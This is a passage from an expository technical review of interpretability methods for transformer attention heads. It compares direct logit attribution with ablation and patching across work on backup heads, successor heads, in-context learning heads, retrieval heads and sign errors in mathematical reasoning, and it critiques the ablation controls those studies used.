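The results for the backup heads were mixed. With the three name movers ablated, the NIE of L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, which most resemble name movers, had about the same effect with or without the ablation. This need not contradict *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which found the backups by the growth in their effects, because its ranking requires only that the backups' effects grow more than those of other heads.

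These figures also cast some doubt on the label "backup compensation", which Vaidyanathan and colleagues give to L9H9's pattern of large PIE and negative INT. The cross-interactions of L9H9 with the eight backup heads, taken one at a time, sum to only about 0.3, while its INT is −2.281. Ablating all three name movers changes the NIE of the negative name mover L10H7 from −1.25 to 0.27, a cross-interaction of about 1.5, compared with at most 0.60 for any backup head. Weaker suppression may therefore explain at least as much of the negative INT as backup heads do.

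The same approach revealed overlap in a circuit that researchers had described as a chain. In the "greater-than" task, GPT-2 small receives a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Ablating the second MLP lowers the model's score by 0.374, ablating the third lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. In a pure chain, ablating both would lower the score by less than the sum of the two separate drops, 0.891, so the two MLPs must partly compensate for each other.

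### The case for reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against removing INT and ranking heads by PIE, because PIE misses the heads whose work depends on others. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who observe in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that statisticians often treat INT as a nuisance, and argue that it can carry clinical information. A large INT suggests that a head's importance depends on the prompt and on what the other heads are doing, and that a search which ranks heads one by one may miss something.

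Finding the PIE and INT of every head takes little compute. Each pair of prompts requires two intact runs, plus two patched runs for each head, or 290 runs for GPT-2 small. The replacement for a head's output must come from a real prompt. Mean ablation defines neither a PIE nor an INT, because it inserts a vector that no input produced.

The sign of INT is informative in GPT-2's name task because the classes of heads were already known. Heads that guide the name movers have an INT well above zero and a PIE near zero, while the name movers have a negative INT and a large PIE. But the sign alone does not determine how a head interacts with other heads. L10H7 and the duplicate token heads both have a positive INT, yet their cross-interactions with S-Inhibition heads have opposite signs. L10H7 does half as much harm without L8H6, presumably because the name movers predict "Mary" less strongly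 and L10H7 has less to suppress.

INT can also fail to detect compensation. If a later component always supplies exactly what an early one does not write, as in the smooth version of McGrath and colleagues' toy model, changing the early component does not change the outcome in either background. Its NIE, PIE and INT are then all zero, even though it has a direct effect. If the later component instead acts as a switch, and the input is 2 in the original run and 0 in the changed one, the PIE is 2 and the INT is −2. A small INT therefore shows that a head's effect is similar in both backgrounds, which can be true even when self-repair is complete in each.

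For the heads tested in GPT-2, INT grew roughly in proportion to how far the researchers moved a head's output from its original value toward its changed one. This looks more like a gradual response whose strength depends on the prompt than like a switch, though averaging over 1,000 pairs could hide abrupt switches that happen at different points.

INT also cannot replace group ablation. It combines a head's interactions with everything that the change of prompt affects, so it cannot identify which other heads are involved. L10H2 has an INT of only −0.07, but its effect grows sixfold when the name movers are ablated. L10H10 has a much larger INT, −0.37, but its effect barely changes. Finding such relations requires joint ablations, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, not counting larger groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues hope that the pattern of INT values can suggest which groups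 to try, but they write that measuring it "is not an escape hatch from combinatorial search". Wang and colleagues found the backup heads more directly, because they already knew what the name movers did and could ablate them as a group.

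## Successor, in-context learning and retrieval heads

In GPT-2 small's name circuit, a head's direct contribution poorly predicts the effect of removing it. Other researchers have still used what heads write to the output to identify those that continue a sequence, help a model learn from examples in its prompt, or retrieve information from a long text. They then ablated these heads to check the choice. In each case the ablation broadly supported the selection, though it often tested something slightly different from what the selection had measured.

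### Heads that write the next item

Some attention heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The same head can turn "January" into "February" and "first" into "second".

They identified these heads from the models' weights. For a token $t$ with embedding $e_t$, they computed

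$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(e_t),$$

where $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP and $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The result is what the head would add directly to the logits if it attended only to $t$. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. A successor head passes for more than half the tokens in a set of numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences. In Pythia-1.4B, head L12H0 scored eight times as high as the next best head.

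The successor head itself seems to do the incrementing, rather than passing on an answer already present in the first MLP's output. Gould and colleagues decoded that output with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, and found that fewer than 1% of the decoded predictions were successors. Most were common continuations, such as "time" after "first".

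Like the copy score for name movers, this test shows what a head would write under simplified conditions. It can't show how often the head attends to such tokens in real text, or what later components do with its output.

### What the 33% and 30% measure

To find out what L12H0 does in practice, Gould and colleagues removed the head's direct effect on every prediction in 128 passages from the Pile, each 512 tokens long. They grouped the increases in loss by type of behaviour and added them up, leaving out predictions that improved. A prediction counted as succession if the correct next token was the successor of one of the five tokens the head attended to most.

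They then repeated the analysis for the total and indirect effects. Succession accounted for these shares of the added loss:

| Effect removed | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |

The percentages are shares of loss rather than of cases, so one prediction whose loss rises by 2.0 counts as much as twenty whose loss rises by 0.1 each.

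Gould and colleagues argue from these results that the direct effect is the largest of the three, but each percentage has a different denominator. Suppose that removing the direct effect adds 100 units of loss, 33 of them on succession, while removing the indirect effect adds 300. Then 5.8% of the indirect effect is about 17 units, roughly half the direct figure, although the percentage is nearly six times smaller. The direct and total effects could also differ in size despite their similar shares. If later components restored half the lost performance on every kind of prediction, the total effect would be half the direct effect, but the shares would be identical.

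The table shows that few of the cases where L12H0 helps by influencing later components involve succession, so its successor function probably works mainly through what it writes to the output.

The paper's main text describes removing the direct effect as inserting the average output and then restoring the original output at the end of the network, but the appendix defines this as removing the *indirect* effect. The mistake is probably in the main text's description, because the appendix gives 6.5% for the indirect effect under mean ablation, far from the 38.2% in the main results.

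"Successor head" is also an incomplete description of L12H0, because the head completes acronyms, such as predicting "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". Acronym completion accounted for 11% of the added loss in the direct-effect test with resampling. Under mean ablation, 28.7% of the added loss fitted none of the four behaviours Gould and colleagues defined.

They also collected 64 prompts containing numbered lists, and L12H0 had the largest direct effect of any head on all 64. They present this as evidence that successor heads are necessary for such lists, but a direct effect cannot establish necessity, because later heads might compensate for the loss of L12H0.

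### Agreement between the scores on everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared DLA estimates with actual ablations on questions about everyday situations and report that the two agreed very strongly. In one of their questions, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the model must choose whether the painting is now north or south of Ali.

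For each question, Studdiford and Lupyan wrote three versions that changed the relation being tested, such as "North" to "South", and three that changed a detail irrelevant to the answer, such as "painting" to "mountain". They inserted a head's output from a changed version into the run on the original question and measured the change in the logit difference between the two options. Direct logit attribution estimates this change with far less compute than patching every head, so they used it to extend their analysis to more models.

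The agreement is much closer than Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla 70B. Part of the difference may arise because they compared only the 45 components with the highest direct effects. Including the many heads with almost no effect of either kind widens the range of values, which tends to raise the correlation even if the strongest heads are just as hard to rank.

Studdiford and Lupyan next looked for the heads that make a model's pattern of errors resemble people's. They ranked heads by how much more each responded to irrelevant details than to the relation, and zeroed those at the top. In Gemma-4-12B, this reduced the correlation between the model's answers and human accuracy more than zeroing random heads did, while zeroing the heads that responded most to the relation reduced it less.

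They conclude that content-sensitive heads are responsible for the humanlike errors, and the ablation supports this for the heads they selected. However, where they used DLA instead of patching, the selection could not find a head that carries "North" from an earlier token to another head, since such a head has no direct effect on the answer. The result is therefore better evidence about heads that write an answer in response to the relation than about all the heads that process it.

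### Recognising a task and learning its mapping

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, after several film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", a model can label a new review. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for heads that contribute to two parts of this ability, task recognition (identifying the possible labels) and task learning (working out which texts go with which label).

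Yang and colleagues point out two problems with using plain DLA to separate recognition heads from learning heads. Recognition heads would be those that most increase the summed logits of all the labels. But replacing "positive" and "negative" with "favourable" and "unfavourable" leaves the task unchanged, and the heads that raise the first pair's logits may not raise the second pair's. Learning heads would be those that most increase the correct label's logit, but such a head may raise the wrong label's logit just as much, in which case it doesn't help the model choose.

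(Yang and colleagues attribute this method to Lieberum and colleagues, whose scores in fact left out any push shared by all four answer letters.)

Their replacement starts from the subspace spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors, which they expect also to cover other words that could serve as labels. Let $P$ be the projection onto this subspace, $h$ the head's output and $y^*$ the correct label. The scores are

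$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Ph\rVert,\qquad
\text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y\ne y^*}\; h\cdot(w_{y^*}-w_y)}{\lVert Ph\rVert}.$$

The recognition score measures how much the head writes within the subspace. The learning score measures how closely what it writes there aligns with the direction from the wrong labels to the correct one.

Suppose there are two labels whose unembedding vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Four hypothetical heads, with the normalisation scale left out, would score as follows:

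| Added to correct label | Added to wrong label | Plain DLA, sum | Plain DLA, correct label | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The correct label's DLA is the same for the first two heads, although only the second distinguishes between the labels. The learning score separates these two heads, but the third head also gets the maximum learning score because its output points in the right direction, even though that output is close to zero. The recognition score does not depend on sign, so the last head, which lowers both labels' logits, scores as high as the first, which raises both.

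### Ablating the two groups

Yang and colleagues ablated the top 3% of heads of each kind in Llama-3-8B and tested the model on seven text-classification datasets, with eight examples in each prompt. They measured its accuracy and how often it answered with any of the labels, right or wrong.

Ablating the recognition heads reduced the proportion of answers that were labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply with it. Ablating the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the proportion of label answers by only about 10%. The model still usually answered with a label, but it chose the correct one less often.

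Ablating an important group of heads could damage the model in general, so Yang and colleagues changed the examples in two ways. First they scrambled the letters in the example texts, which left no mapping to learn. Ablating the learning heads then made almost no difference, while ablating the recognition heads was still very damaging. Next they restored the texts and replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1". Ablating the recognition heads now had little effect, while ablating the learning heads hurt performance as it had with the original examples. Together, the two results form a pattern that general damage would not produce.

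The second result is a little puzzling, because the recognition heads overlapped substantially across datasets with different labels. If they recognise labels in general, the model should need them for "0" and "1" too. Perhaps other heads handle labels whose meaning is unrelated to the task.

Recognition heads, many of which are also induction heads, attend more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attend more to the text the model has to classify. Learning heads also tend to be in earlier layers, so more components can respond to their output, and the effect of ablating them may include much that the learning score does not measure. Ablating only their direct effect would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from what they write towards the correct label.

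Yang and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to prompts that contained no examples. The recognition heads' outputs raised accuracy to about the level reached with examples, which makes it unlikely that most of these heads suppress labels. The learning heads' outputs helped less with classification but more with writing a positive or negative film review, a task with no fixed list of answers.

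### Retrieval without copying

Earlier work defined a retrieval head as one that finds a relevant passage in a long text and copies the answer from it. Researchers detected such heads by checking whether the token a head attended to most was in the passage and matched the token the model produced. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) argues that this test misses heads that attend to one word and write another. If a passage connects someone called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki", which it could do because earlier layers had already moved information about Yuki to that position.

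The NoLiMa benchmark hides a fact in a long text and asks a question whose wording may share nothing with the fact. On this benchmark, the highest score any head achieved on the old test was 0.03, compared with 0.97 when the model could copy the answer directly.

Their own score divides a head's direct contribution among the positions it attends to. If $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $v_j$ the value vector there, $W_O$ the head's output matrix and $w_y$ the answer's row of $W_U$, position $j$ contributes

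$$\phi_j=\alpha_j\,w_y\cdot W_O v_j .$$

Added over all positions, this gives the head's DLA without the normalisation scale. For a relevant passage $R$ of $n$ tokens in a text of $N$ tokens, the score is

$$\sum_{j\in R}\phi_j-\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\notin R}\phi_j .$$

The fraction scales the contribution from the rest of the text down to the length of the passage, so a head that raises the answer equally from every position scores zero. Gema and colleagues average the score over the answer tokens in all trials that the model answers well enough.

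In the paper's illustration, a 12-token passage contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Scaled to 12 tokens, the second figure is 0.23, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives the head a score of about 4.5. The score is high because the passage contributes far more *per token* than the rest of the text. A head can therefore score highly by writing selectively from a passage, even when most of what it writes comes from elsewhere.

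Gema and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring heads in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on 800 new trials. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads reduced ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating 50 heads chosen by the most effective older method reduced it only to 0.292, and ablating random heads barely changed it. With the highest-scoring heads ablated, the model could still do simple arithmetic and recall facts that were not in the text.

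Ablating these heads also impaired literal copying in five of the six models, though less severely, so the heads are not specific to non-literal retrieval. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, ablating them lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. But in the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models, ablating heads chosen by the literal-copying test reduced MuSiQue performance more.

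### Is the ablation result circular?

Gema and colleagues consider the objection that, because they chose these heads for raising the answer's logit, removing them should lower that logit whether or not the heads retrieve anything.

This is true by definition for the direct effect under zero ablation. Self-repair could offset the fall in the total effect, but ablating fifty heads that all support the answer would probably still cause some loss. The preserved arithmetic performance doesn't refute the objection, because heads that write the answer on one task may not write anything useful on another.

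As a control, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the lowest scores. All these scores were negative, which they take to mean that the heads contribute to the answer mostly from outside the passage. They say these contributions are as large in absolute terms as those of the top heads. Ablating the bottom heads still left ROUGE-L close to its original level, about where random ablation left it. This suggests that a large contribution to the answer's logit is not enough to make ablating a head hurt performance.

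This counts against the simplest form of the objection, but a negative score can have more than one cause. In a text with the same lengths as in the illustration, a head that contributed nothing from the passage and 24.9 from everywhere else would score −0.1. So would a head that wrote nothing from elsewhere and lowered the answer by 0.1 from the passage, as a copy suppression head might. Removing the second head should help the model, so finding that its removal does no harm would not answer the objection. Gema and colleagues give no figures for the size or sign of the bottom heads' total contributions, which are needed to tell these cases apart.

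The type of ablation also favours the control. Gema and colleagues call it mean ablation, but they replace the head's query, rather than its output, with an average. The head then spreads its attention roughly evenly over the text and still outputs information from the tokens it attends to. A 12-token passage in a 3,000-token text receives only 0.4% of that attention, so a head that relied on the passage loses most of the information it took from there. A head that gathers small contributions from the whole text may keep much of its original effect. A fairer test would replace the outputs of both groups of heads, with the groups matched by their total contribution to the answer.

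Another comparison in the same paper provides better evidence against circularity. Gema and colleagues ranked the heads again using only the attention weights $\alpha_j$ instead of $\phi_j$. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B still reduced ROUGE-L to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating the top 20 by attention reduced it to 0.118, while ablating the top 20 by written contribution reduced it only to 0.369. Because the attention ranking doesn't use the answer's logit, the drop in ROUGE-L can't result merely from choosing heads that raise that logit.

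The comparison also limits the case for the new score, because attention to the passage accounts for much of its success. This may be partly because the ablation itself disrupts attention. Including information about what each head writes mainly makes the selection more reliable across models. Only the full score found heads whose removal caused severe or complete failure in all six.

Attention is a worse guide in other tasks. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to continue patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. Some heads attended mainly to the one symbol that differed from the rest, which looks useful. But with 800 such heads removed, Llama-3.1-70B still answered 63.5% of the questions correctly, down from 71.5%. Removing 800 random heads left it below 50%.

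Removing heads did the most damage when they were chosen by patching, which inserts a head's output into a prompt with a scrambled pattern and measures how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Across the 17 models, removing the top 12.5% of heads by this measure lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points more than removing random heads. A version of the circularity objection applies here too, since both the selection and the test measure effects on the correct answer. But patching lets later components respond, so it can select heads that have no direct effect on the answer.

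### Groups of heads and single heads

Gema and colleagues ablated heads in groups, which does not show how much each head matters, so they also tested heads one at a time in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They removed or scrambled the relevant passage, restored one head's output from the intact prompt, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose relative to its strongest competitor. Only two of the ten highest-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also among the top ten by logit contribution.

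Gema and colleagues recommend treating the heads found by their method as an important group, rather than assuming each one is important on its own. Ablating the heads together supports the claim that the group is needed for retrieval, but some of them may contribute little.

In Gemma-3-12B, several heads in the first layer scored highly by logit contribution but not by patching. Gema and colleagues suggest two explanations: later components might change or cancel these heads' output, or parallel heads might compensate for the loss of any one of them. The second fits the experiment less well, because the patching restored a head's output in a run where the passage was missing or scrambled. Without a usable passage, parallel heads would have had little to contribute, so they should not have hidden the restored head's effect. In GPT-2 small, the name mover L9H9 ranked first in a similar test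 even though other heads could do much of the same work. Cancellation has been seen in GELU-4L, where later heads mostly erase the output of the first-layer head L0H2. Measuring how much of the first-layer heads' output survives Gemma's later layers would show whether the same thing happens there.

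## Sign errors in mathematics, and when an ablation can be trusted

The first-layer heads in Gemma-3-12B scored highly on their direct contribution to the answer but poorly on patching. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found the same mismatch and its reverse when they investigated why language models swap plus and minus signs in calculations. Where DLA and ablation disagreed, they trusted ablation. That is reasonable only if the ablation removes the right thing and the researcher compares its effect with a suitable control. A separate audit of GPT-2 small found problems with both the ablation and the control.

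### The errors and the measure

When asked for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, Qwen-2.5-72B answered 323 instead of 83. The calculation combines four terms with alternating signs. The model got the size of every term right but wrote a minus instead of a plus before the third. The rest of its working followed correctly from the wrong expression.

Agarwal and colleagues collected 1,528 errors of this kind and 1,725 correct solutions from Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The problems involved computing determinants and integrating by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign with each use. The researchers used a discovery set to choose which components to test, then checked the results on held-out problems.

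They replayed each model's own solution up to the token before the sign, then measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's logit. When the written sign is wrong, a component with a positive DLA pushes towards that error, and an ablation that weakens the error lowers the lead. If the lead falls below zero, the sign flips.

Depending on the model and task, 70% to 100% of the errors with a clear final lead had their largest lead in the last quarter of the network. MLPs made most of the direct contribution there. To test whether attention also mattered, the researchers scored the heads in the last 13 layers by DLA and ablated a few of them at the position before the sign.

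### Heads whose scores disagree

These are the clearest disagreements, all from the discovery set:

| Head | Task | DLA | Change in lead when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 L36H33 | Determinants | +2.89 | −0.46, then +0.01 on a rerun |
| Phi-4 L36H33 | Integration by parts | +3.99 | −0.23, then −0.04 on a rerun |
| Gemma L60H5 | Integration by parts | about 0 | −1.01 |
| Gemma L60H4 | Integration by parts | about 0 | +1.36 |

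L36H33 had the largest DLA of any head in the five models, and its DLA was larger than that of every MLP layer in Phi. If nothing downstream had responded, removing it would have lowered the lead on determinants by 2.89. The final normalisation probably can't explain the shortfall by itself, because Phi's median lead on these errors was 17.8 and the normalisation scale would have had to shrink by about 16% to make up the whole loss.

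Agarwal and colleagues attribute Phi's resistance to redundancy. Fifteen of its late MLP layers push towards the wrong sign on determinants, and ablating all fifteen lowered the lead by only 1.34 on average. But they do not report how later components changed when only L36H33 was ablated, so the cause could be self-repair, or later components no longer erasing the head's output. In either case, the DLA may accurately measure the head's direct effect.

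The rerun is harder to explain. Running the same model on the same text should give nearly the same result each time, so something in the code or set-up probably differed between the run that gave −0.46 and the one that gave +0.01. The researchers treat the later result as correct without explaining the difference.

### Why do Gemma's heads score zero?

Gemma's two heads show the opposite disagreement. Removing L60H5 weakened the wrong sign, while removing L60H4 strengthened it, although neither seemed to write anything for or against it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these heads act only through later MLPs. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, numbered from 0, so only the MLP in layer 60 and the attention and MLP in layer 61 could pass on the heads' influence.

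The scores are averages that round to −0.00 and −0.01, but large contributions can cancel to give an average near zero. In both of Gemma's discovery sets, exactly half of the errors had a minus where a plus belonged. A head that always pushed towards minus by 1 logit would score +1 on those errors and −1 on the rest, for an average of zero. The MLP in layer 58 similarly contributed +2.18 to the written sign on determinant errors when that sign was minus and −0.98 when it was plus, which averages only about 0.28 over all the errors.

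However, cancellation is a less convincing explanation for a whole group of heads. No late head in Gemma had an average score larger than about 0.01 in magnitude, while the strongest head in each of the other models scored between 0.36 and 3.99. This suggests a cause that affects all of Gemma's attention scores.

One possible explanation is an extra normalisation step. Gemma 3 models normalise an attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a score computed before that step would be on the wrong scale. The researchers checked that the head scores add up to the attention layer's score, but the scores would add up even if they were all computed before the normalisation. Gemma also normalises MLP outputs, and its MLP scores look ordinary, which is evidence against this explanation.

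It is therefore unclear whether the zeros come from the method or the model. Scoring plus and minus errors separately, using each head's contribution as it enters the stream, could settle this. To test the proposed route, one could ablate L60H5 while holding the layer-60 MLP and all of layer 61 at their original outputs. If the heads act only through those components, the lead should barely change.

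### Can an error be located in one head?

In Qwen, L77H44 had the highest DLA of any late head on determinants. Ablating it lowered the lead by 0.17 on 147 held-out errors and flipped no signs. Ablating five late MLP layers together lowered the lead by 2.52, so the head had under 7% of their effect. But comparing one head with five layers exaggerates the difference, since the single MLP layer with the largest effect lowered the lead by only 0.46. Removing all of layer 77's attention at once also flipped no signs, which is stronger evidence than this comparison.

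The comparison is also uneven because the researchers may have ablated heads and MLPs differently. One appendix describes replacing each MLP's output with its mean, while another describes removing only the part along the direction that separates minus from plus.

Attention mattered more in Gemma. On held-out integration errors, removing all the tested heads that pushed towards the wrong sign lowered the lead by 0.80, compared with 0.91 for the late MLPs on the same errors. Agarwal and colleagues instead compare the 0.80 with 1.73, the MLP figure for only those errors with an initial lead of at least 2, which makes attention look less important.

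They conclude that no single head carries the wrong sign and that several late MLPs write it redundantly. They also warn that DLA alone is not enough to determine whether a head matters. Their statement that no single head changed the lead by more than 0.46 conflicts with the Gemma results in the table, but even the Gemma heads with larger effects did not control the sign by themselves.

The experiment doesn't rule out an important role for attention elsewhere. The researchers ablated between 5 and 12 heads per model, chosen from a DLA ranking, and only at the position before the sign. The correct sign depends on earlier text, and only attention can bring information from earlier positions. A head that passes the MLPs information about how many terms the model has already written could be essential without appearing in this search.

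### An ablation that removes part of every head

Trusting ablation over DLA also assumes that the code removes the intended head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* identifies an existing implementation that fails to do this because it zeroes a slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads.

In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers, and the layer's output has 768. If $z_k$ is what head $k$ produces and $W_k$ is its block of the matrix, that output is $\sum_k W_k z_k$. The correct and faulty ablations of head $h$ remove

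$$\underbrace{W_h z_h}_{\text{correct}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{P_h \sum_k W_k z_k}_{\text{faulty}},$$

where $P_h$ keeps 64 of the 768 output coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The faulty version removes a small part of what every head writes and leaves most of head $h$'s own output in place. To remove the head, the code must zero its 64 numbers *before* the matrix multiplication.

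The faulty ablation changes the model's output, so it can seem to work. A safer test is to check that the code zeroes the chosen head's 64 numbers and leaves the other heads' alone. The effects of the faulty and correct ablations differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head (a nat is a unit of log probability), more than twice the average effect of ablating a random head correctly. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model, the two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated.

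### Measures that hide an effect

The audit used a copying task in which the model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, then must supply the fourth. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of these right. It solves none of the addition problems used for comparison, so no ablation can lower its accuracy on addition.

Accuracy can also miss damage on the copying task. If an ablation lowers the right word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, that word is still the model's first choice, so accuracy doesn't change. The log probability falls by about 0.41 nats, so *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* recommends measuring log probability instead.

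Counting flipped signs can hide effects in the same way. In Phi, the held-out leads averaged about 20 logits before ablation. One combined ablation of MLPs and attention lowered the lead by 6.70 logits on determinants and 7.11 on integration by parts, but flipped no signs.

Log probability also has a ceiling. If only two tokens are plausible and the right one leads by 7 logits, reducing the lead to 6 lowers its log probability by less than 0.002. The lead in logits is a better measure when the model is very confident.

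### Controls for a large effect

Some of the top five heads in a ranking of 144 may be there by chance. The audit therefore ranked the heads on 100 examples and measured the top five on another 100. It compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer as the top five. The layer-matched sets help avoid mistaking the importance of a layer for that of a particular head, which was a risk because three of the top five were in the first layer, where an ablation can affect everything that follows.

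On the held-out examples, ablating one of the five heads lowered the correct word's log probability by 0.412 nats on average. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched heads, and no control set had as large a drop as the five. Each head was ablated separately, so these averages don't show the effect of ablating several together.

The five heads were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. They do not include 5.5 or 6.9, the induction heads from the name circuit, even though the task requires the kind of copying that induction heads perform. Perhaps the model has enough induction heads to make up for losing any one of them, but the audit did not ablate them as a group.

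The heads may not be specific to copying either. Ablating them also lowered log probabilities on addition, by about two-thirds as much as on copying. The difference between the two effects was 0.139 nats, and random sets of heads gave a difference at least as large about 8% of the time (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* therefore claims only that ablating the heads has an effect that exceeds its controls, not that the heads play a role in induction.

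Addition is a weak comparison task because the model cannot do it. Ablation may have made the model less likely to produce numbers at all. A task that the model performs well without copying would be more informative.

Agarwal and colleagues used 40 random sets of five MLP layers as controls. In Phi, on held-out determinant errors, ablating the five chosen layers lowered the lead by 0.19 on average, while ablating random sets lowered it by 2.70. Because the chosen layers had less effect than random ones, this result does not support the claim that they were necessary.

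Layer-matched controls can also strengthen a finding. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made of repeated symbols. It then tested the model on sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open", asking which of two states had more support. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads matched by size and layer.

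Even a fall larger than in such controls may mean only that the ablation disrupted the model. Suppose a model's preference for one answer is 2 when most of the evidence supports that answer and 0 when most opposes it. An ablation that leaves the preference at −5 in both cases has removed the effect of the evidence, but perhaps only by breaking the model. Li and colleagues therefore also replace the heads' outputs with their average outputs from the opposite condition. If the preference then rises from 0 to 2, or falls from 2 to 0, the heads carry information that can change the answer in the expected direction.

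### When zero and mean ablation disagree

In a small informal experiment in 2026, ablating the same head in two ways gave opposite results. A researcher working alone trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the residual stream into features, on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to repeated words. Zeroing head L12H3 reduced the feature's activity by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its mean increased the activity by 7%.

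The researcher took the first result to be an artefact because the head had never output exactly zero in training. Another possible explanation is that the mean preserved the signal being tested, since it came from prompts that all contained a repeated word. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem on the name task by averaging over sentences without a repeated name.

Taking the mean over text without repeated words would help separate the two explanations. The code printed with the experiment also intervenes on the attention module's output, where the projection error can occur, so one should first check that the code isolates the head. The result comes from one layer of one model, and the researcher did not try resample ablation.

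Zero ablation removes even the constant part of the head's output, which mean ablation keeps, so a large effect from zero ablation need not mean that the model relies on information about this particular prompt. Resample ablation inserts information from another input. If the head normally identifies an athlete's sport, its output from a prompt about a different athlete may push the model towards the wrong sport. Accuracy could then fall below chance, whereas mean ablation over many athletes might only reduce it to chance.

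The audit of GPT-2 small used only zero ablation, so the five heads may supply something constant that the model needs for most text. That would also fit the fact that the evidence that they are specific to copying is weak.
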